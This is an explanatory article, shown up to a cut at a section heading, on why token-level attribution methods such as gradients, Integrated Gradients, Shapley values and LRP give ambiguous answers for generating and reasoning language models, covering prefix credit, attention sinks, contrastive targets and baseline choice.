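# Why token-level attribution breaks down for reasoning and decisions in large language models

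## What is token attribution, and where did it come from?

Token attribution explains a chosen output of a language model by scoring how much each input token contributed to it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit the model reads and writes. If a model labels a film review "negative", for example, an attribution method might give "dull" a high score and "the" a score near zero. Researchers first developed most of these methods for image classifiers, where they scored pixels, and later applied them to text with few changes.

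### How a language model produces a token

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, because the tokeniser splits "Krusty" into "Kr" and "usty" and "Krab" into "Kr" and "ab". The model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, and does all its later arithmetic on these embeddings.

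The arithmetic runs through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. At each position it compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_i$ for that position and every earlier one, and turns the comparisons into weights:

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. The block's output is the weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, where the $v_i$ are another set of vectors called values. A layer has many attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector already at that position, so a token's vector accumulates information from all the preceding text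 as it passes through the layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the Krusty Krab question, the most probable next token is "No", with a probability of about 36% (a log-probability of about −1.02). The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Huang and Chan (2026) write this as a rule in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, where each output token $y_t$ depends on the prompt $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and on all the earlier outputs $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, which form the generated prefix.

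Many current models write intermediate text, called reasoning tokens or the chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates these tokens the same way it generates any others, drawing each one from the same vocabulary and adding it to the input for the next step.

An attribution explains a single number, called the target, such as the logit of "No" or the log-probability of a whole answer. Below, $f$ is the function that maps the input embeddings $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to the target.

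### Scores from gradients

The cheapest methods ask how sensitive the target is to a small change in a token's embedding. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ is a vector, and its length gives a score, the gradient norm:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

One backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes the scores of all tokens at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to score pixels for a network that sorted images into 1,000 classes. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a coefficient shows how much a pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's coefficients. For colour images, they scored each pixel by the largest gradient magnitude across its colour channels.

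A norm is never negative, so it cannot separate a token that raised the target from one that lowered it. Gradient times input keeps the sign:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

In a linear model this is exactly each feature's contribution, its weight multiplied by its value. In a deep network it can go badly wrong, and a one-variable example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is enough to show how. Take

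$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. Gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$ as well. Yet $x$ is the only input there is, and moving it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. This is saturation: the input has already done its work, and nudging it a little further changes nothing.

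Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by looking at the whole route. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, and it adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

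With baseline 0 and input 2, the points on the line are $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance $2 - 0$ gives a score of 1.

That 1 equals $f(2) - f(0)$, and the match is no accident. Integrated Gradients has the property of completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

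$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This follows because the total change in $f$ along the line is the integral of its rate of change, and the chain rule splits that rate into one term per input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the right total, but not that each token gets the right share. A method that assigned the whole difference to the first token of every prompt would still satisfy it. The total also depends on the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image or, for text, a zero embedding.

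### Scores from removing tokens

Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It deletes or replaces one token, runs the model again and records the change:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. The image version is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. They wanted to find out if the classifier located the object or got by on the surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and when the square covered the face but left the ball in view, the top prediction became "tennis ball". The procedure is easy to understand, and it costs one extra run per token.

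Removing one token at a time misses what tokens do together. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, address this by measuring a token's effect in the company of every possible subset of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, and $v(S)$ is the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present. If the tokens arrive one by one in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ arrive before token $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the target when token $i$ arrives.

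*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. It proved that, among methods that approximate a prediction by a sum of one term per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The terms add up to the prediction. A missing feature gets no credit. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every context, the feature's score does not fall. This solution is unique only after someone defines "missing." In text, a missing token might be deleted or replaced with another one, and these two choices define different games.

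The formula runs over $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features, or one sentence of text. Beyond that, programs use a sample of the subsets. Mindful Modeler estimates that explaining one predicted token still takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model.

The methods can disagree even when they are applied correctly to very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two of them on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). The table adds the other methods and includes the saturation example for comparison. In both examples, the change in output to be explained is 1, and removing an input means setting it to 0.

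| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ and ½ |

Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers are present. Leave-one-out gives each number 1 unit of credit, because removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. The credits add up to 2, but the output is only 1, so leave-one-out lacks completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, still call the choice between its answer and the Shapley answer somewhat subjective.

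Attribution methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input, the path from it to the actual input, and what it means for a token to be absent.

### Scores passed back through the layers

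Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts at the output and works backwards. Bach and colleagues designed it in 2015 to find the contributions of single pixels, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to the transformer, the architecture described above, to measure the relevance of attention heads. The target's value is the initial stock of relevance. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

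$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $i$ to $j$. If a neuron has relevance 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. Each layer therefore has the same total relevance as the one above it. This property is called conservation, and it implies completeness. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value near zero.

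The rule suits a layer that takes weighted sums. A transformer also multiplies attention weights by values, both of which depend on the input, and it applies softmax and rescales its vectors in normalisation layers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers applied the LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward ones. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the missing operations:

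- When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half the relevance of the product.
- At a softmax with outputs $s_i$, the rule is $R_i = x_i\,(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j)$, where $R'$ is the relevance arriving from above. This amounts to gradient times input for that one operation.
- Normalisation layers pass relevance through unchanged. A linear approximation at the actual input would lose about 99% of it.

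The softmax rule does not strictly conserve relevance. Softmax returns equal shares even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues let a constant term absorb part of the relevance. They report that most variants that force this part back onto the inputs can become numerically unstable. AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. In a test where they replaced tokens in order of their scores while Llama 2-7b predicted words from Wikipedia, AttnLRP scored 10.93 on their measure, compared with 4.05 for Integrated Gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input. A later paper, *Revisiting LRP*, points out that such methods also break conservation by ignoring the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position.

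Sundararajan and colleagues make the more basic objection that LRP may score the same inputs differently in two networks that compute the same function with different internal wiring. Gradients and Integrated Gradients always give the same scores for both networks. LRP's inconsistency is a defect if the goal is to explain the function from input to output, but it may not matter to someone who wants to know how a particular network computed its output.

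The remaining candidate is attention weights, which the model already computes. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the fraction of token $i$'s value vector that enters the mix at one head in one layer. It doesn't reliably measure the token's importance, because the weights are the same whichever output token is being explained. They also leave out the feed-forward blocks, where, as Achtibat and colleagues note, other researchers have located much of a model's factual knowledge. And a token can have a large weight but contribute nothing to the output if later layers don't use its value vector. Attention rollout chains the weights of all layers together, but it still isn't specific to one output.

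### What the image classifiers taught

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model depends on, whether or not it looks convincing. Faithfulness is harder to establish than completeness, which can be shown with algebra. The usual tests of faithfulness remove high-scoring tokens and measure the effect, but these tests have problems.

In the early years, people mostly judged the maps by eye or by how well they located the object. A map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog looks like an explanation of the answer "dog". Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs and got an error of 46.4%, a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels.

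Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depended on the network at all. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, block by block from the output down, until all 17 blocks were random. A map that explains what the network has learned should degrade as its weights are replaced. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method based on gradients at the last convolutional layer, did change. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not change at any stage, and neither did those from its combination with GradCAM.

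Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave intermediate results. The bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks were randomised, and a rank correlation that ignored signs stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply something by the input, so the input's shape survives even if the other factor is noise. Adebayo and colleagues observe that for a linear model with random weights, the gradient looks like white noise and Integrated Gradients looks like a noisy copy of the picture. The same argument applies to token embeddings, since gradient times an embedding also depends on the size of the embedding.

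In a further test, they shuffled the training labels so that the networks had nothing general to learn, then trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which involves no model or training, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

The randomisation tests' verdicts on particular methods are less settled than they first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained more than one object but the label depended on only one of them, and both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed. The task plausibly matters because, when a picture contains a single object, a map of that object looks right for almost any network. This result weakens the case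 against Guided Backpropagation, but it does not support judging a map by its looks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats results like these as a statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. Across 300 film reviews, many of the network's internal measurements correlated with the review's sentiment at the conventional 5% significance level.

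The paper acknowledges that a standard correction removes that particular artefact. Its demonstration concerns internal activations, and for attribution it relies on the 2018 checks and on studies showing that small changes to an input can alter the map without changing the prediction. But its practical advice applies well to attribution too. It recommends running the same method on randomised versions of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly different result. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest attainable p-value is then 1/21.

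It argues that the deeper problem is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. Attribution methods that work from inputs and outputs are vulnerable to this because different accounts of a model can agree on every input anyone has tried. More data of the same kind will not show which account is right. It proposes restricting in advance which explanations are admissible, and stating that restriction explicitly.

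All of this happened in a setting that suited attribution. The network of Simonyan and colleagues received one fixed image and returned one score for each of 1,000 classes. The score for a class was the obvious number to explain, and only the pixels could receive credit for it. A text generator is also a classifier at each step, as Mindful Modeler points out, but its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 200,000 for GPT-5, and it classifies again for every token it writes. Attributing a six-token reply to the eight-token Krusty Krab question already produces 48 scores, one for each pair of prompt and reply tokens. The input also changes, because "No" is part of the output at the first step and part of the input at the second. By the time a reasoning model reaches its answer, most of its input may be text it wrote itself.

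## What question does an attribution score answer when a model writes many tokens?

A generated token is first an output and then an input for later tokens, so "explain the output" can mean several things. To explain the second token of the Krusty Krab reply, for example, we have to decide whether the first token, "No", may receive credit for it.

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that returns a grid of scores, one for each pair of input token and generated token. For models that process the source text separately from their own output, users can include or leave out the generated prefix, which is the text the model has written so far. Including the prefix helps explain why a model stops writing after "yes", while scores for the source text alone can match the words of a translation to the words of the original. The two settings answer different questions,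 and readers can't tell from a coloured map of the scores which question it answers.

### Five choices behind a set of scores

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone states five choices, which together make up an "Attribution Contract":

- the score, meaning the number to explain, such as the logit or log-probability of a token
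- what stays fixed while the method varies the rest of the input
- the output that the number belongs to, which may be one token, a phrase or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- the features eligible for credit, such as the prompt alone or the prompt plus the generated prefix

In Nguyen's example, a model receives the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and writes "Le chien est noir." At least three attributions are possible.

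| Attribution | Number explained | Held fixed | Eligible for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-only | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Whole-span | log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | the French sentence | prompt |

The next-token and prompt-only maps both apply Integrated Gradients to the same model and text. The next-token map assigns most of the attribution to "Le chien est", which is reasonable because those three words make an adjective likely. The prompt-only map assigns most of it to "black", the word that "noir" translates.

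Holding the prefix fixed keeps "Le chien est" in the model's input at every point of the calculation, but the method no longer varies those tokens. In Integrated Gradients, this means setting their baseline equal to their real embeddings, which makes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ zero, and so their score is zero too. The remaining scores add up to the prompt's contribution *given* the prefix, which can be much less than its contribution to the whole sentence.

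For gradient times input and leave-one-out, computing the next-token map and ignoring the scores on the prefix gives the same prompt scores as holding the prefix fixed, because neither method changes the prefix while it scores a prompt token. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values vary many tokens together, so a prompt token's score depends on which other tokens vary, including those in the prefix.

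Whole-span attribution relies on the fact that the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$. For Integrated Gradients, the whole-span map is the sum of the prompt-only maps for each token, so "dog" can earn credit for "chien" as well as "black" for "noir". Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score prompt tokens for a whole response without using gradients:

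$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y_{1:T} \mid x)}{p(y_{1:T} \mid x \text{ with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator includes every vocabulary token that could stand at position $i$, each weighted by its probability given the rest of the prompt. A high score means that knowing the actual token makes the response much more likely.

A map that attributes a single late token only to the prompt misses some of the prompt's influence. "Noir" is masculine because "chien" is, and the model wrote "chien" because the prompt said "dog". If the method holds "chien" fixed, "dog" gets little credit for the adjective's gender. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) object that methods relating each generated token directly to the prompt discard the influence that passed through earlier generated tokens. A practitioner may want the direct influence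 or the total, and Nguyen's framework requires only that they specify which.

A method that removes part of the prompt can keep the original answer and measure how likely it still is, or it can let the model write a new answer and compare the two texts. Nguyen treats these as different questions. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, tried both, since some commercial models return text without probabilities. The rankings from log-probability clearly differed from those based on text similarity, and even two similarity measures agreed only to a rank correlation of 0.75 on news summaries. The 88 participants in their survey thought that maps based on one similarity measure explained the model better than maps based on log-probability. However, the survey measured how the maps look to people, and the automated tests favoured log-probability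 when it was available.

The generation process matters most for models that do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a masked or noisy sequence and fills it in over many rounds. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one can ask which prompt words led to "Paris", what explains a half-finished version of the text, or in which round the model settled on "Paris" over another capital. Answering the last question means scoring rounds instead of tokens.

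### How the credit divides in practice

Nguyen measured the effect of some of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many alternative feed-forward blocks. The model answered 120 factual questions from a public dataset, Natural Questions Open, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each answer token, with a zero embedding as the baseline, and let every earlier token receive credit. Ignoring signs, the credit divided as follows:

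| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The system prompt holds standing instructions, and the software adds template tokens to mark where each message begins and ends. The model's own words received slightly more credit than the question, even in very short answers. The first token of an answer has no prefix, so the prefix's share probably grows with the answer's length, and a long chain of thought is a much harder case.

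Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and on average the two top-five lists shared 56% of their tokens. So scoring the prefix along with the prompt gave the prefix a share of the credit and also changed which prompt tokens looked important.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating credit on a model's own generated tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. Reading the 29% as evidence that the model was partly ignoring the question is an example of this mistake.

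Nguyen illustrates this with a hallucinated summary. A model summarising a company report might write that the firm has its head office in Boston, although the report never mentions Boston. A next-token map attributes "Boston" mostly to "head office in" and very little to the report. But "head office in" would score highly before the name of almost any city, true or false, because those words make a city likely. The map correctly shows what helped to predict the next token, but the report's low score does not rule out that something in the report suggested Boston.

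To find out which part of the report led to a word in the summary, the practitioner should hold the summary so far fixed and assign credit only to the report. The scores might then point to a sentence about a university in Massachusetts. This map suggests a different repair from one that also credits the summary, because it points to a passage in the source rather than to how the model continues its own text.

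Holding the summary fixed can hide an earlier mistake. If the model had also invented the phrase "the Massachusetts firm" two sentences earlier, the prompt-only map would be computed with that phrase already in place. It would explain only why the model chose Boston after making the first mistake. In that case, the earlier phrase is the output that needs explaining.

### Attention sinks

Template tokens, which contain no information about the question, received the largest share in Nguyen's experiment, 36%. Much of that went to the start token, which marks the beginning of the sequence. Nguyen thinks this is because the start token acts as an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little content.

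Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. The attention weights at each head must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It tends to go to the earliest tokens because every later token can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only the most recent 1,024 in memory. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose to 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. When they replaced those first four with line breaks, it was 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

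Later experiments support this account. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues found that 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3 on ordinary text, and 91% did so on random tokens. The sinks did not appear when they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80% of attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the start token. In a head they examined closely, that token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it changed almost nothing. They argue that sinks let heads stay idle and stop information from different tokens blurring together.

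A model can still depend heavily on its attention sink. Barbero and colleagues trained small models that always had a start token in first position, and removing it afterwards raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A high attribution score for the start token may therefore be faithful, because removing the token would make the prediction worse. But removing it would have much the same effect for any prompt, so the score provides no information about this particular prompt.

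Many researchers exclude such tokens. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ignore attribution to the start token in all their experiments in *ADAG*, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes holding the template markers fixed and leaving them out of comparisons between attribution maps. Without the template tokens, Nguyen's figures give about 45% of the remaining credit to the prefix, 39% to the question and 16% to the system prompt. But excluding the start token may not remove every sink. When an experiment in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token to the sixteenth position, a sink still formed there, and another formed at the ordinary token that now came first. In a prompt without a start token, a content word in first position could get a high score for the same reason.

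### The same token, three different rankings

Nguyen also varied the score while keeping the output token the same. The logit, log-probability and probability ranked the prompt tokens quite differently, even though all three put the candidate output tokens in the same order.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Shared top-five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
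| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The reason lies in the gradients. Write $z_v$ for the logit of vocabulary token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability. For the chosen token $y$,

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability equals the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients for all tokens in the vocabulary. If a prompt token raises every logit by 2, its attribution score is 2 for the logit but 0 for the log-probability, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

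Integrated Gradients can also rank tokens differently depending on whether it attributes probability or log-probability. The two gradients are related by $\nabla p_y = p_y \nabla \log p_y$, so at any single input they differ by the same factor for every token and give the same ranking. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points between the baseline and the input, and $p_y$ changes along the way. Suppose token A raises the log-probability from −6 to −3 in the first half of the path, and token B raises it from −3 to −1 in the second half. Measured in log-probability, A gets 3 and B gets 2. Measured in probability, A gets about 0.05 and B about 0.32. The order reverses because B's increase starts from a higher probability, where each unit of log-probability adds more probability.

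The exact correlations are less reliable than the algebra. They come from one attribution method and one small model, OLMoE, on 120 of the dataset's 3,610 validation questions, with answers of no more than 16 tokens. Nguyen used a second model, a diffusion model, only to test completeness. Integrated Gradients did not reliably satisfy completeness on OLMoE because the model's choice of experts changes along the path. Numerical error may therefore account for some of the reordering, although the rankings still beat random ones in most deletion and insertion tests. Longer answers or another method could give quite different percentages.

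### Asking "why this rather than that?"

Because the probabilities add up to one, the gradient of the log-probability can also take this form:

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_v p_v \,(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_v)$$

It compares the chosen token with every alternative and averages the results. Contrastive attribution compares the chosen token with one alternative that the user names, called the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) developed contrastive explanations for text classifiers. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied the idea to language models, where a single prediction determines many things at once, including part of speech, tense and meaning.

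Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction. Here "from" does matter, because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain the choice of verb. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", the important word was "dog". For "barking" rather than "walking", it was "stop". The method only changes the target:

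$$s_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\big(z_{\text{barking}} - z_{\text{crying}}\big)$$

Taking the difference between two tokens' logits cancels anything that raises both equally, so "from" no longer gets credit for making any "-ing" verb likely. It also no longer matters whether we use logits or log-probabilities, because the difference between two tokens is the same in both. In the French example, the choice of "noir" over "blanc" should be attributed to "black", while the choice of "noir" over the feminine "noire" should be attributed to "chien", if tokens in the prefix can receive credit.

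Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, where a known word determines the correct form. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 kinds of sentence and two models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched the known word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the advantage was greater when the known word was further from the prediction.

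The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students made 4,000 guesses in all about which of two possible next words GPT-2 had given a higher probability after a text. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. For input erasure, a form of leave-one-out, switching to the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%, but the share of explanations that students called useful rose much more, from 46.5% to 64.9%.

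The user still has to choose the foil, and each foil gives a different attribution map. The choice is natural when the decision is between known options, such as approving or refusing a loan. It is harder when the alternative is a whole answer, because after the first token where two answers differ, the model is continuing two different texts. Sarti and colleagues' library can force a model through an alternative text and attribute it token by token. They caution that this approach is limited when the forced text is far from what the model would normally write.

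## How much does the choice of baseline change the result?

A baseline is an input to compare the actual input with, just as a foil is an output to compare the actual output with. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because of how people assign blame. When we call something a cause, we compare what happened with what would have happened without it, so an attribution needs an input from which the cause is absent. In Integrated Gradients, the baseline determines the total that the scores must add up to and is the starting point of the line along which the method collects gradients.

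A black image seemed a natural baseline for photographs because it shows no object and an object classifier's output on it is close to zero. The scores then add up to roughly the classifier's output on the photograph, so a reader can ignore the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output on the baseline is near zero. But even in vision, a black pixel, such as one in the darkest part of a black dog, scores zero however much the classifier relied on it, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$.

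Text has no obvious equivalent to a black image as a baseline. A photograph can be darkened gradually and still be a photograph, but a token is either present or absent, and the vocabulary has no entry for an absent token. A common substitute is a vector of zeros, but Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that this vector could lie close to the embedding of a word with a definite meaning.

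The check for a near-zero output doesn't carry over well either. It suits a sentiment classifier whose output is zero when the evidence is balanced. A logit has no neutral value, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A log-probability near zero would mean that the model gave the token a probability near 1 even without the prompt. A contrastive target has a neutral value, since the difference between two logits is zero when both tokens are equally likely.

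### Same output, different credit

Finding a baseline with an output of exactly zero still doesn't settle the scores. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, and call the baseline $(a, b)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which goes from $b$ to 1 along the straight line and so averages $(1 + b)/2$. Multiplying by the distance that $x_1$ travels gives its score, and the same steps give the score of $x_2$:

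$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - a)\,\frac{1 + b}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (1 - b)\,\frac{1 + a}{2}$$

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row satisfies completeness, and every baseline passes the near-zero check. The baseline (0, 1) leaves $x_2$ at its real value, which is how Integrated Gradients holds a token fixed. Negative values, like the one in the baseline (0, −1), are common in embeddings. Shapley values give the same five splits, so switching to them doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline.

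Prompts often behave like this product. In the translation example, the model outputs "noir" only if the prompt contains both "black" and the instruction to translate into French. How the credit divides between them depends on the baseline. Nothing in the model determines which baseline is right, so the user has to decide what "missing" should mean.

### What can stand for a missing token?

Researchers have used several stand-ins, and each gives the score a different meaning.

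| Stand-in | Question the score answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | What changes when the token's vector shrinks to nothing? | Zero need not mean "no information" to the model |
| Padding token | What changes when filler replaces the token? | The filler's embedding may be arbitrary |
| Mask token | What changes when the model knows that a token is there but not which one? | Many models have no mask token |
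| Average embedding | What changes when a blend of the vocabulary replaces the token? | The blend matches no real token |
| Deletion | What changes when the text lacks the token? | The remaining text may be broken |
| Plausible replacement | Why this token rather than another that fits? | The score depends on the replacement |

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) set up zero, padding, mask and average baselines for a classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. All four baselines keep the real embeddings of the markers at the beginning and end of the text, so these markers always score zero. The same precaution would help with the start token of a generative model, because if the baseline replaces an attention sink, the sink's score partly measures the disruption from removing it.

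Deletion works for leave-one-out and Shapley values but not for Integrated Gradients, which needs a baseline vector to interpolate from. There is also more than one way to delete a token. Cutting it out of the text shifts every later token one position earlier. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, avoid this shift by blocking attention to the token in every layer, which leaves a gap at its position.

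A plausible replacement keeps the text normal but removes less information. If "white" replaces "black", the French sentence still needs a colour, so "black" gets credit only for which colour it is, not for the presence of a colour word. The probabilistic score of Shilpika and colleagues weights all possible replacements instead of choosing one.

Most of these difficulties arise because the baseline may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. If the probability of "noir" falls sharply when half the prompt is replaced with zero vectors, the model may have needed those words, or the strange input may have disrupted it in some unrelated way. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about Shapley values, which are computed by mixing real and baseline features in combinations that may not have appeared in training. They raise it too about the usual tests of attribution, where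 an output can fall simply because the altered image looks unnatural. Integrated Gradients also introduces unfamiliar inputs, because it evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the prompt.

### The case for the mask token

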